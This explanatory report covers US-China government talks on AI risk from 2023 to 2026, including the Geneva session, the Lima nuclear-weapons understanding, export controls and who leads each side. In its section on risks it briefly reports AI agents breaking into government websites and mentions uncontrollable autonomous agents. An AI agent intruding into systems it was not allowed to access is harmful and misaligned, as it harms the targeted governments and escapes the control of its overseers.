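# What AI diplomats can negotiate between the United States and China, and how each country's developers would respond

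## The talks between the United States and China, and the terms used about them

Since 2023 the governments of the United States and China have talked, with long interruptions, about the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Meanwhile, companies in both countries have competed to build the most capable AI systems, largely with their governments' encouragement. In September 2026 the two governments turned the talks into a standing dialogue and agreed to set up a line of communication for AI incidents.

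Such talks may not change what the companies do, because the companies do not take part in them. A company that spends an extra three months on safety tests may lose customers and investors to one that does not, whatever the two governments have told each other. This competitive pressure is the incentive to move faster, or to take less care, because a rival may otherwise get ahead. Governments feel it too. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, who leads the American side of the dialogue, has warned that "there is no day after tomorrow" if China wins the AI race, according to The Business Times' *Bessent hails 'very successful' China talks on AI, trade*.

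Bessent and his Chinese counterpart, Vice Premier He Lifeng, are AI diplomats in the broad sense that they negotiate with other governments about AI, whatever their titles. Both spend most of their negotiating time on tariffs.

### The meetings since 2023

- Woodside, California, 15 November 2023: President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed to open government talks on AI.
- Geneva, 14 May 2024: officials from the two governments held the first of these talks and compared their views of the risks.
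- Lima, 16 November 2024: Biden and Xi agreed that people, and not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.
- The gap, from late 2024 to May 2026: Geneva had no second round, and Donald Trump replaced Biden in January 2025. Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, that October, but with an agenda of tariffs, rare earths, chips and Taiwan, as the Los Angeles Times set out in *Trade deal or trade truce?* (2025).
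- Beijing, 13 to 15 May 2026: Trump and Xi discussed AI and agreed to launch talks between their governments. These would be the first on AI under Trump, as the Washington Examiner noted in *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).
- New York, 20 September 2026: Bessent and He agreed to set up a dialogue on AI, and the American side proposed that each country notify the other of serious incidents.
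- Washington, 24 and 25 September 2026: during Xi's state visit the two presidents confirmed the dialogue and agreed to create the incident channel.
- Shenzhen, 19 November 2026: Trump and Xi met beside the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit and agreed, by Bessent's account, that no major military operation should start without a human involved.
- Miami, 14 and 15 December 2026 (planned): the presidents intend to meet at the G20 summit, for the fourth time in the year. On 5 December the Russian news agency Interfax, in *Cи Цзиньпин примет участие в G20 во Флориде* (2026), reported Trump's statement that Xi would come.

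China's Ministry of Commerce placed the AI dialogue under the economic and trade consultations that Bessent and He lead, as Global Times reported in *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. The ministry counted the September exchange as the first session and expected another before the end of November. Before the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said it would advance the dialogue, but press accounts describe a meeting of presidents rather than a second session.

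The two governments use different names for the subject of their talks. The presidents agreed to use "super intelligence", or SI, according to a White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Trump prefers this term because he thinks "artificial" makes the intelligence sound "fake". Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported the same agreement as one about artificial intelligence in *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). Asked about the difference, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said that China respected the American wording, according to *Пекин коментира американските изявления относно бъдещето на изкуствения интелект* in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa. Respecting the wording does not commit China to using it. The difference matters little while officials only exchange views, but an agreement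 that limited what a company may build would have to define what it limited.

### The systems and the risks under discussion

The talks concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A developer is a company or laboratory that trains such models or models close to them in capability. A single general-purpose model can write commercial software, explain a laboratory procedure, search a network for weaknesses and, as an "agent", carry out long tasks online with little supervision. Negotiators therefore cannot separate dangerous products from profitable ones as arms control separates nuclear warheads from power stations, a separation that took decades of work.

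Four kinds of risk come up.

The two governments' interests overlap most plainly on misuse of AI by criminals or terrorists, because the danger comes from a third party. Bessent has said future sessions could cover the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

AI-enabled cyberattacks are a more awkward subject for the talks because both countries fear attacks on power grids and other infrastructure, but each also suspects the other. In an interview after Shenzhen, Bessent said "dangerous" Chinese models were being used in current cyberattacks and called the American lead in AI the best defence, The Straits Times reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

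A military accident could happen if a commander acted on a system's false warning, or if one side mistook an automated action for a deliberate attack. At the Washington summit, the two sides addressed part of this problem outside the AI dialogue by agreeing to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, as ABC News reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

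Loss of control means that people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. Most officials treated this as a distant possibility until 2026. Then, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*, agents from the American company OpenAI broke into an Australian government portal and several US government sites, and reports of similar episodes at other laboratories followed. These intrusions were limited in scale and far less serious than a system that nobody can shut down, but they gave the negotiators actual incidents to discuss. Bessent's list of possible topics includes uncontrollable autonomous agents.

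### Why export controls enter every conversation

Export controls are US rules that restrict the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. They affect AI because a developer needs many thousands of these chips to train a frontier model, and more to run it for customers. A country with fewer chips can still produce good models, but it can run fewer experiments and serve fewer users.

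Washington has changed its restrictions on China's access to AI chips several times. In August 2025 Trump let Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, sell more of its products to China in return for 15% of the revenue. By November 2026 the best chip Chinese buyers could get with a licence was Nvidia's H200, from the company's second tier. On 16 November, three days before the presidents met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department also restricted remote access, in which Chinese companies rent computing power in data centres abroad. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, as Global Times noted in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

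Many American officials see the export controls as protecting a military advantage as well as a commercial one. Nicholas Burns, Biden's ambassador in Beijing, told the Los Angeles Times that easy access to advanced semiconductors would help the Chinese army compete with American forces. Beijing continues to demand relief from the controls. The Washington research institute CSIS, in *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026), judged that China was using the calmer relationship partly to prevent new controls.

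The American side has tried to keep AI and export controls apart. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said after the New York meeting that export controls had not been on the agenda for the AI discussion. Even if that is so, the subjects are hard to separate, because the same two men lead both sets of talks. A Chinese official who hears an American proposal for restraint will also remember that the United States already restricts China's supply of chips.

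### Kinds of talks and kinds of promises

All the meetings in the outline above were official talks, or Track I, between representatives who could speak for their governments. Unofficial talks, or Track II, bring together scientists, former officials and other experts who can't commit their governments to anything. One example is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. Participants in unofficial talks can try out an idea without their governments having to defend it, and they can discuss technical details that there isn't time for at a summit.

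A political commitment is a public promise between governments that creates no legal duty. A government that breaks one damages its reputation and may face retaliation from the other side. The published results of the US-China talks on AI, including the incident channel and the Shenzhen understanding, are all political commitments. A binding commitment creates a legal duty and has consequences if a party breaks it. For example, the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles obliged the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy a whole class of weapons, and it gave each side the right to send inspectors. Those inspections were a form of verification, which is any way for one side to check that the other keeps an agreement.

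Even a binding commitment between states would not by itself oblige a developer to do anything. The two governments would first have to agree on a rule. Each would then have to turn it into domestic law or an order with legal force, have a regulator enforce it against companies that may be national champions, and be able to verify that the other had done the same. So far, the talks have produced agreements to communicate and an understanding about the conduct of armed forces, but no rule about how developers train or release models.

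### The developers and the distance between them

The main American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, which is now part of Elon Musk's company SpaceX. The heads of OpenAI, Google, Meta and SpaceX attended the White House dinner during Xi's visit, as Business Today reported in *Trump Xi meet*, but they were not parties to the agreement. The best-known Chinese developers are DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance, Moonshot AI and Zhipu AI. Several of them release their leading models as open-weight models, which means they publish the trained parameters. Anyone can then run or alter the models, and nobody can recall them.

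In late 2026 the best publicly released Chinese models are some months behind the best American ones, and The Business Times says Chinese products are quickly narrowing the gap. This comparison may understate the American lead, because the leading American laboratories have stronger unreleased models.

The United States appears to lead China by more in chips than in models. Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are "probably many years behind". American officials and companies say the gap in models is smaller partly because of distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one. They accuse Chinese firms of doing this systematically. Beijing calls the accusation groundless. The dispute matters for the talks because, with a lead of only a few months, an American developer that paused for half a year might end up level with its Chinese rivals or behind them.

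### Four positions on what talks can do

Neither government has offered to slow its developers down. Two days before the Washington summit, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control AI" (The Korea Times, *Xi says US, China reach new trade arrangement during summit with Trump*, 2026). He also wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China took the same view (Mint, *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*). Xi speaks much more about safety and human control than Trump does, but when American technology leaders called for a slower pace, China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fear-mongering". People who follow the talks have reached four different conclusions about what to expect.

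Some argue that talks will not end the competition, because the financial and military rewards for being ahead are too large for officials to negotiate away. They also expect each side to suspect the other of using safety as a pretext to catch up or stay ahead.

Xi told Trump that China and the United States had more reasons to cooperate on AI than to compete, as Global Times reported in *Xi says China, US have more reasons to cooperate than compete* (2026). China says it wants the bilateral dialogue to continue but regards the United Nations as the main channel for governing AI. Its foreign ministry repeated this position days after the summit, as Xinhua reported in *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

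Others argue that narrow agreements are worth having even if the competition continues, because rivals can warn each other of accidents and compare methods of testing models without much trust. Bessent takes this view. In a speech reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release while competing for supremacy.

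The most demanding position is that only a binding limit on the pace of development would be enough. On this view, an incident channel lets governments hear about a disaster sooner but leaves every developer with the same reasons to hurry until it can be confident that its rivals are under the same limit.

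## What American negotiators met in Geneva and Lima in 2024

The Biden administration held one session of official AI talks with China, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. It ended without an agreement, and American officials still cite it when they argue about what to expect from Beijing. Six months later, in Lima, Biden and Xi did agree, but only on a sentence about nuclear weapons.

### The mandate and the two delegations

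At Woodside in November 2023, the two presidents gave their officials three main subjects to work on. Two of them, counternarcotics and military communication, revived cooperation that China had frozen. The third, a dialogue on AI risks, was new, so officials had no earlier agenda or format to build on. According to the Los Angeles Times, Xi and his foreign minister, Wang Yi, seemed serious about wanting an emergency line for AI between the two capitals when they were at Woodside.

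According to the White House's later summary, the presidents saw a need to bring together government experts from both countries to address the risks of advanced AI systems. This brief mandate did not specify the experts' field, so either someone who tests AI models or someone who has spent a career on relations with the United States would qualify.

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, agreed with Wang to launch the AI dialogue during twelve hours of talks in Bangkok in January 2024. A few days later, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Future of U.S.-China Relations*, Sullivan said the two governments had very different ideas about governing AI, so the dialogue would concentrate on managing risks. He also told the audience to expect further updates to the chip export controls, which the Biden administration had introduced in October 2022 and revised in October 2023. He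 said American officials had been telling their Chinese counterparts in advance where the controls were heading. The Chinese delegation therefore went to Geneva knowing that the controls would probably tighten whatever happened there.

A senior American official described a modest aim to reporters, saying that the focus was on how each side defined risk and safety, as Dou reported in The Washington Post.

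Tarun Chhabra, the White House's senior director for technology and national security, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology, led the American delegation. They brought colleagues from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department, which administers the export controls. Yang Tao, who headed the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation. It drew its members from the foreign ministry, the ministry of science and technology, the ministry of industry and information technology, the National Development and Reform Commission (the state planning agency), the Cyberspace Administration (which regulates the internet and AI services) and the Communist Party's central foreign affairs office.

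The two delegations talked for seven hours in a hotel, with about nine officials on each side, according to The Japan Times. The Chinese officials represented six bodies, so most of those bodies can have sent only one or two people. Their delegation included agencies that regulate AI in China, but a diplomat responsible for relations with the United States led it.

### Two statements about one meeting

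The two sides issued no joint statement, and nobody had expected one. Each government published its own, and the two overlap only in part.

The White House called the discussion "candid and constructive". It said the two sides had exchanged views on AI safety and risk management. It also said the United States had stressed the need for safe, secure and trustworthy AI systems and had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC". A spokesperson did not specify the kind of misuse, according to Star Tribune's *In first AI dialogue, US cites 'misuse' of AI by China*. The White House did not mention export controls.

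China's foreign ministry described the Geneva talks as professional and constructive, according to a translation by the website Geopolitechs. The ministry said that both sides had presented their views on the risks of AI and how to govern it, and had recommitted themselves to what the presidents agreed in November 2023. It also said that China wanted the United Nations to lead in governing AI, and that its delegation had taken "a stern stance" on American "restrictions and pressure". Geopolitechs concluded that the meeting had produced very limited consensus and nothing material.

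Chinese state media were more positive. In China Daily, *Talks open window for cooperation* (Xu and Yang, 2024) presented the session as a new platform for the two countries to learn from each other's experience of regulation. Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024) combined the complaint about American "suppression" with praise from observers for China's responsible attitude. Beijing seems to have come to the meeting partly to object to the controls, government to government, and by that measure the day went reasonably well for it.

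### How the Americans remember it

The American recollections are much harsher than the American statement. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the US delegation arrived with high hopes but soon lost them. They said the Chinese officials dismissed worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned the conversation to export controls, which Beijing sees as another effort to hold China back.

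Center has described the day in similar terms under his own name. In WVIA's *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit*, an NPR interview from the week of the Washington summit in September 2026, he said the Geneva talks were meant to frame an agenda. He said the American side "took the mandate seriously" and the Chinese side "decided to play for geopolitical advantage". He described his counterparts as courteous and professional throughout, but complained that they followed their standard diplomatic playbook and chose not to take the risks of AI seriously.

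Singer (2026), who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, writes in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that the two sides "expected to have different conversations about AI". In Singer's account, the United States sent technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks in detail, while China sent foreign policy experts who wanted the export controls lifted.

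Such a meeting can stall because each delegation raises the subject it came to discuss and finds nobody on the other side who can negotiate about it. Suppose an American specialist asks how Chinese laboratories check whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. A diplomat from the North America department probably doesn't know, and has no instructions to find out in front of the Americans. The diplomat then asks when the chip restrictions will end. The specialist has no power to end them, and Singer notes that Washington rejected any exchange of chips for safety commitments that year.

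The Economist gave a stronger version in *MAD problem* (2026). According to its sources familiar with the talks, the Chinese officials refused to discuss AI safety until the United States lifted its chip controls. Taken literally, this is probably too strong, since both governments said at the time that they had set out their views on risk. Sullivan later wrote that both had identified critical areas of risk that needed further work, although he agreed that the session had no significant results. All of these accounts would fit a Chinese delegation that was willing to discuss safety in general terms, but not in detail while the controls stayed in place.

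The Americans also disagree about why the Chinese officials behaved as they did. Sullivan, who supervised the policy but did not lead the delegation, gives two reasons. First, he told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". He also points to different priorities. Many American developers are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do any intellectual task a person can, while Chinese policy put more weight on spreading AI through factories and services. Sullivan said American talk of AI escaping human control sounded abstract and not very relevant to officials with that priority.

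Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden and took part in the Geneva talks, doubts the second explanation. He does not believe China was uninterested in AGI or unaware of its risks. He thinks it fell behind because it lacked computing power, not because it chose another path. He cites the heads of leading Chinese laboratories, who have complained openly about the shortage, and some of whom have said they may never catch up.

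The disagreement matters for planning another round. If Sullivan is right, Chinese officials might engage once the risks look less abstract to them, whereas Remler's view implies that the officials in Geneva understood more than they admitted and that better evidence would not have moved them. But the remarks Remler cites come from Chinese technologists, mostly in 2026. They show what those technologists wanted then, and are only indirect evidence of what diplomats and regulators believed in May 2024.

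### Why Beijing saw the meeting differently

In Geneva, Beijing objected to particular American measures. It had already protested the Commerce Department's limits on advanced chips, and in August 2023 Biden had signed an order restricting American investment in China's AI industry. The American side treated these as national security measures, separate from talks about safety, but they were the most pressing AI issue for the Chinese government because its companies could not buy the best chips.

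The Chinese delegation also sought to reverse the tightening limits on technology and suggested that the two countries consider joint AI research and development projects, according to China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024). Washington was unlikely to accept, since it was restricting the same technology for fear of its military uses.

Since leaving office, Sullivan has spoken more frankly about how far the controls were meant to reach. On the podcast The Cognitive Revolution in 2025, the host, Nathan Labenz, suggested to him that a policy that began by keeping chips out of weapons had come to deny China the general economic benefits of AI. Sullivan rejected this. He said the United States was not trying to stop Chinese patients from having AI doctors, but could not allow chips for one purpose and forbid them for another, because Chinese technology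 companies have close ties to the army. He also said he wanted the United States to win the race to very powerful AI, and that denying China the best chips would help.

A Chinese official could believe all of that and still conclude that the Americans were asking China to discuss the dangers of frontier AI while trying to keep China from developing it. Suspecting a trap does not seem paranoid, even if the Americans were sincerely concerned about safety.

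The foreign ministry's statement did not explain why it had put a diplomat in charge, but several reasons are plausible. Yang's department deals with American policy, which China had come to complain about. The first meeting also had to frame an agenda, which is ordinary work for diplomats. Technical specialists might also have revealed too much. On the day of the talks, Associated Press' *Top US and Chinese officials begin talks on AI in Geneva* reported that American experts hoped to learn something of Beijing's thinking about AI, on which it generally said little. Some people in China fear that requests to share safety data are a way of obtaining the country's technical secrets, according to *MAD problem*.

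Tong Zhao, an arms control specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, told The Economist that Chinese strategists are also generally sceptical of agreements with a technologically stronger counterpart. He traced part of this scepticism to the "unequal treaties" that foreign powers imposed on China in the 19th century, which have left officials wary of any deal that might fix the country in second place.

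Chinese officials could have had any of these reasons and still believed that AI poses risks. Center could also be right, since a government can have good grounds for caution and still use a meeting to seek an advantage.

### The sentence on nuclear weapons

Sullivan tried to arrange a second round of talks. In August 2024 he spent 14 hours in meetings in Beijing with Wang, Xi and a senior general, Zhang Youxia. In the White House's *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan in Press Conference* (2024), he listed work towards another session on AI safety and risk among the subjects discussed. That session never took place, but the two governments did finish a separate piece of work that they had begun before the dialogue.

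The idea goes back at least to June 2023, when Sullivan suggested that the main nuclear powers might agree to keep "a human in the loop" for the command, control and deployment of nuclear weapons, according to Deccan Herald's *US will try to bring China into arms control talks*. On 16 November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed on something narrower. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) states that they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". It also called on both countries to consider the risks of military AI carefully and to develop it prudently and responsibly.

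The first sentence covers only the decision to use a nuclear weapon, and omits command and deployment, which Sullivan had included in 2023. This is narrower than the agreement described by the Los Angeles Times, which would keep AI out of nuclear command and control. The published wording would allow an AI system to analyse radar data, estimate whether an attack was under way and recommend a response, provided that a person then made the decision. A false alarm from such a system could still lead a frightened commander to launch without anyone breaking the promise.

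The presidents did not define human control or set out a way for either country to check on the other. Only the vaguer second sentence covers conventional weapons. The result is a political commitment that places no obligations on developers.

It is unclear who negotiated the agreement, because Sullivan did not name the officials who drafted it, either in Lima or in his later essay. He and Wang ran the most senior regular channel between the two governments, with long meetings in Vienna, Malta, Bangkok and Beijing, so they probably reviewed the text. When a reporter in Lima asked whether China had changed its position, Sullivan said only that the two sides had not had the agreement at Woodside and now they did. This suggests that the American side had already wanted it a year earlier.

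Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, says the sentence took more than a year to negotiate. He says politics made it difficult, though he concedes that it may look like an easy win because hardly anyone argues for giving nuclear weapons to a machine. By his account, Chinese officials routinely distrust American proposals for reducing risk. Russia had also opposed similar language in international bodies, so China could not agree without visibly departing from its partner's position.

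That year's record supports him on the difficulty. Official talks on nuclear arms had resumed briefly and then stalled, according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint. China had declined to sign an American declaration on the responsible military use of AI that more than 50 governments supported. Reporters in Lima also reminded Sullivan that Beijing had recently refused to back a document from a Seoul meeting that ruled out using AI in nuclear launches. NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) pointed out that China had never made this statement before.

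Neither side announced any American concession on chips in exchange for the Lima understanding on nuclear weapons. Xi raised the export controls in his opening remarks in Lima, Biden defended them, and they stayed in place. The controls had crowded out discussion of safety in Geneva, but in Lima the two presidents reached an understanding despite disagreeing about them. The most likely explanation is that China gave up very little. The understanding revealed nothing about Chinese models, slowed no Chinese company, and concerned the decision to use nuclear weapons, which political leaders everywhere want to keep for themselves.

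In the White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Sullivan said that he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing nuclear weapons over to AI. He worried instead that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on basically anything in either field, and he argued that "you need to start somewhere". He later called the agreement "a breaking of the seal" because it showed that the two governments could manage a risk together while competing hard.

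Sullivan's argument depends on the Lima sentence leading to further agreement. The understanding reached in Shenzhen in November 2026 gives his argument some support, because it applies a similar principle to major military operations. But the understanding came two years later, under another American president, and it is not clear that its negotiators started from the Lima text.

### What the Trump administration did with it

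The sentence came eleven days after Trump won the election. Asked in Lima whether he had any assurance that the next administration would carry it out, Sullivan answered, "No, obviously not." Biden told Xi that a new government would take over on 20 January and that both countries needed stability until then. Biden carried no messages between Xi and Trump.

Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that he advised Trump's team during the transition to pick up the AI dialogue, but found them far more laissez-faire about the technology and not particularly interested. Three days before he left office, he said publicly in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) that Trump should try to work with Xi on a global framework for AI, much as earlier governments had done for nuclear weapons. Axios expected Trump to go "full speed ahead" instead, in close partnership with the heads of technology companies.

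Sullivan's account of the handover gives only one side, and his own administration had sent mixed signals. Axios reported that Biden's senior officials said privately that staying ahead of China in AI mattered more than any other concern, and that they imposed further chip controls in their last days in office. Trump's team therefore inherited advice to continue the dialogue, along with more of the chip controls that had dominated it in Geneva.

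The dialogue lapsed. Trump and Xi agreed to "work together" on AI when they met in Busan in October 2025, according to *MAD problem*, but no official AI talks followed that year. Interest returned in the spring of 2026, after the American developer Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding weaknesses in computer systems that the company withheld it from the public. The Los Angeles Times reported alarm in both capitals and quiet discussions about reviving the idea of an emergency channel. In May, Sullivan said the administration's attitude had changed within a few weeks.

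Even then, the next session did not take place until September, twenty-eight months after Geneva. Bessent and He now led the two sides, and both were far more senior than the officials who had met in 2024.

### How much weight the recollections can bear

Almost everyone who has described Geneva in detail is American, and most of them spoke in 2026, when a new round was being planned and they had advice to give. Their memories tend to match their advice. Center, who expects China to seek little beyond competitive advantage, remembers the Chinese side seeking it in Geneva. Sullivan, who wants senior officials to keep talking, wrote that the meeting itself was an important step. The Chinese sources are a ministry's statement and articles in state media. They show what Beijing wanted to say publicly, but not what Yang reported to his superiors or what his delegation thought of the American presentations.

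The evidence is therefore stronger for some parts of the story than for others. The Chinese foreign ministry's statement and the later American recollections agree that China objected to the export controls, and neither government claimed any new commitment. The claim that Chinese officials dismissed the most extreme risks rests on American testimony, though several people give it and Sullivan's milder account doesn't contradict it. Center infers that the officials did so to gain an advantage, but fear of a trap, or a delegation without the authority to say more, would have produced much the same seven hours of talks.

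One day of talks, six months before an American election, is also weak evidence of what a sustained dialogue could achieve. Center himself thinks conditions have changed. He told NPR that more Chinese researchers now take the risks seriously, that China is more confident because it has capable models of its own, and that its leaders speak more openly about safety.

Lima is better evidence than Geneva because both governments endorsed the result. It shows that Beijing will accept a limit on its own armed forces without getting chips in return, at least when it gives up little by doing so. It also shows how slow these negotiations are, since agreeing on one uncontroversial sentence took more than a year. Neither meeting tested whether talks can restrain developers, because the negotiators didn't ask each other for anything that would have noticeably affected a company.

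## What an AI diplomat does

The meetings in Geneva and Lima each lasted a day or less, but most of the work of negotiating about AI happens before the delegations travel and after they return.

### From mandate to follow-up

The work starts with a mandate, because when two presidents announce that their governments will talk about AI, officials have to work out what that means. Ryan Hass directs the China centre at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and helped run Xi's 2015 state visit on the American side. In the Brookings podcast *From Geneva* (2026), he said that Trump and Xi had created an expectation of progress by announcing talks in May when they knew they would meet again in September. The September meeting gave their officials a deadline, but officials also need a position that the agencies at home will support, and those agencies have different interests. The Commerce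 Department administers the chip controls, for instance, and the armed forces have AI systems to keep secret. In the related field of cybersecurity, the US government deliberately spreads responsibility across agencies, according to GAO's *Cyber Diplomacy*, testimony to Congress from the federal audit office. The State Department's cyber bureau was still trying to clarify its role.

Next, the official chooses a delegation. Specialists can discuss how to test a model, but only senior officials can make promises, and they may not understand the tests. Each government also has to guess whom the other will send, and both guessed badly in Geneva.

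Negotiators define terms early because later promises depend on them. Before the New York meeting, the consultant Paul Triolo expected the two sides to try to agree on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model, the Washington Examiner reported. The two sides can also use the same words to mean different things, a problem that Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat who is now a fellow at the research organisation GovAI, discussed in the newsletter ChinaTalk shortly before the Washington summit. When Xi calls for AI that is "secure and controllable", he may mean that it should be safe for its users, or that China should control its own technology and be secure against foreigners.

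Kimmel also recalls that during Xi's 2015 visit, each government promised not to support hacking to steal trade secrets "with the intent of providing competitive advantages" to its companies. Neither side trusted the other to judge intent, and the agreement soon failed. An AI agreement that banned "malicious" uses without defining them could fail in the same way.

The official also has to settle the agenda before anyone travels. Hass called the 2024 session "shambolic" and blamed a lack of diplomatic preparation. Bessent wants the two countries to begin the new dialogue by agreeing on the main dangers, according to *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*. Kimmel would start smaller, with a working group on one or two subjects that begins with easy information sharing and takes on harder work later.

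An AI diplomat also has to decide whether to keep AI apart from other disputes. Kimmel would leave export controls in the economic talks, where the governments already discuss them. This works only if both sides accept the separation. After Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022, China suspended talks on military matters, law enforcement and climate change, although her trip concerned none of them. An official can also link subjects, for example by offering tariff cuts in return for a promise about AI. The offer gives the other side a reason to agree, but the promise may last only as long as the tariff cuts.

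After the meeting, the official reports to the agencies and the president, and has to judge whether the other side was negotiating or just attending. This can be hard to tell from a friendly day of talks. Kimmel warns that both governments may want to talk without taking action, perhaps to improve a summit document that has little substance or to delay binding rules.

Follow-up is easy to neglect because the publicity is over by then. The Business Times noted that a working group in New York continued the discussions the next day. But agreed arrangements can still fail when someone needs them. During the 2023 spy balloon crisis, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to reach his Chinese counterpart on an emergency phone line, but the Chinese army did not connect the call.

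### Who has held the role in Washington

Under Biden, two parts of the State Department had a role in AI diplomacy. The Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy opened in 2022 under Nate Fick, a technology executive and former Marine officer, who confronted Chinese officials over intrusions into American infrastructure. According to a State Department job advertisement, one of the bureau's offices formulated and coordinated foreign policy on AI and other new technologies. On 3 January 2023 the department also opened a special envoy's office, which was to be a centre of expertise on AI, biotechnology and quantum computing, and to deal with foreign governments about them. The department's *Establishing the Office of the Special Envoy for Critical and Emerging Technology* (2023) presented the office as part of a wider modernisation. Center was acting envoy when he went to Geneva.

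Trump's secretary of state, Marco Rubio, reorganised both offices in 2025. He proposed a new Bureau of Emerging Threats, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) thought would build on the envoy's work. But Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations noticed that the envoy's office was missing from the plan, and told Cybersecurity Dive that the changes would lead to "fragmentation and turf battles".

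On 11 July 2025 the department fired all five civil servants in the envoy's office, along with about ten people in the cyber bureau, Cybersecurity Dive reported. The department moved the team that handled international cybersecurity to the new bureau. The rest of the cyber bureau now reported to the under secretary for economic growth instead of the deputy secretary of state, the department's second-ranking official. A spokesperson said that many of the offices being cut were outdated or duplicated others. Some of the work on AI had been duplicated, but civil servants stay when political appointees leave and diplomats rotate to other posts, so by firing them Washington probably lost some of what it had learned in Geneva.

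The Bureau of Emerging Threats opened in March 2026 under Anny Vu, a career diplomat who had recently run the US embassy in Beijing as chargé d'affaires, according to teiss' *US government launches new bureau to track cyber threats*. It covers AI and belongs to the State Department's arms control wing. In August the Senate confirmed Adam Cassady, 51 to 47, as ambassador for cyberspace and digital policy, a post that had been vacant since Trump returned to office. His remit under the new structure was unclear, according to Nextgov's *Senate confirms Adam Cassady to run State Department cyberspace bureau* (2026). In *Statement of Adam Cassady* (2026), he described the cyberspace bureau's work to senators as covering supply chains, trusted technology and an open internet, but did not include talks with China about AI risks.

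On 6 May, Reuters' *US, China weigh launch of official discussions on AI, WSJ reports* (2026) cited a report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was leading the American side of those talks. He probably got the role because he already met senior Chinese officials regularly, and the State Department had broken up the offices that might otherwise have led the talks.

### Who has held it in Beijing

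China's foreign ministry, which led the Chinese side in Geneva, treated the AI dialogue somewhat like earlier climate talks, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The climate talks covered a technical subject but also gave the two countries something to cooperate on when relations were poor. The ministry was still speaking for China on the AI dialogue in May 2026, when it announced that the presidents had agreed to new talks.

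Beijing took longer than Washington to choose a lead. A source told Reuters that He Lifeng was one possibility because he was Bessent's counterpart in protocol, ThePrint reported. The other was Ding Xuexiang, who sits on the Communist Party's seven-member Politburo Standing Committee and coordinates policy on technology, AI and semiconductors. He Lifeng came to the talks with responsibility for trade with the United States rather than for AI. He had held that role since before the AI talks, and discussed trade with Bessent and Greer by video in December 2025, according to Pakistan Today's *Chinese vice premier holds call with US treasury secretary, trade representative* (2025).

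Beijing chose He, so Washington's decision to send its Treasury secretary probably helped determine who would speak for China. The commerce ministry, rather than the foreign ministry, then announced the first session, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. The technical ministries may still take part. The same Reuters source thought that Yin Hejun, China's science and technology minister, and Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, might attend.

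### What changes when finance officials lead

The talks are now higher-level and more regular. Bessent and He can take a question straight to their presidents, which an acting envoy can't easily do. The New York meeting was the eighth round of their economic and trade consultations, so AI is being discussed in a series of meetings that both governments already want to continue.

However, AI is only one of the subjects at those meetings. In New York the same negotiators discussed tariff reductions, a trade council, an investment council and the extension of earlier trade arrangements. According to the newsletter aisafetychina, Bessent listed planned talks on "AI protocols", along with trade and investment, as the three most important achievements of the Beijing summit in May. That ranks AI highly, but it doesn't show how much meeting time AI gets.

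The arrangement also makes the AI dialogue depend on trade relations. If the consultations collapsed over tariffs, the dialogue would have no other forum. But both countries have strong economic reasons to keep the consultations going, so the dialogue might survive a crisis over Taiwan that would stop ordinary diplomatic talks.

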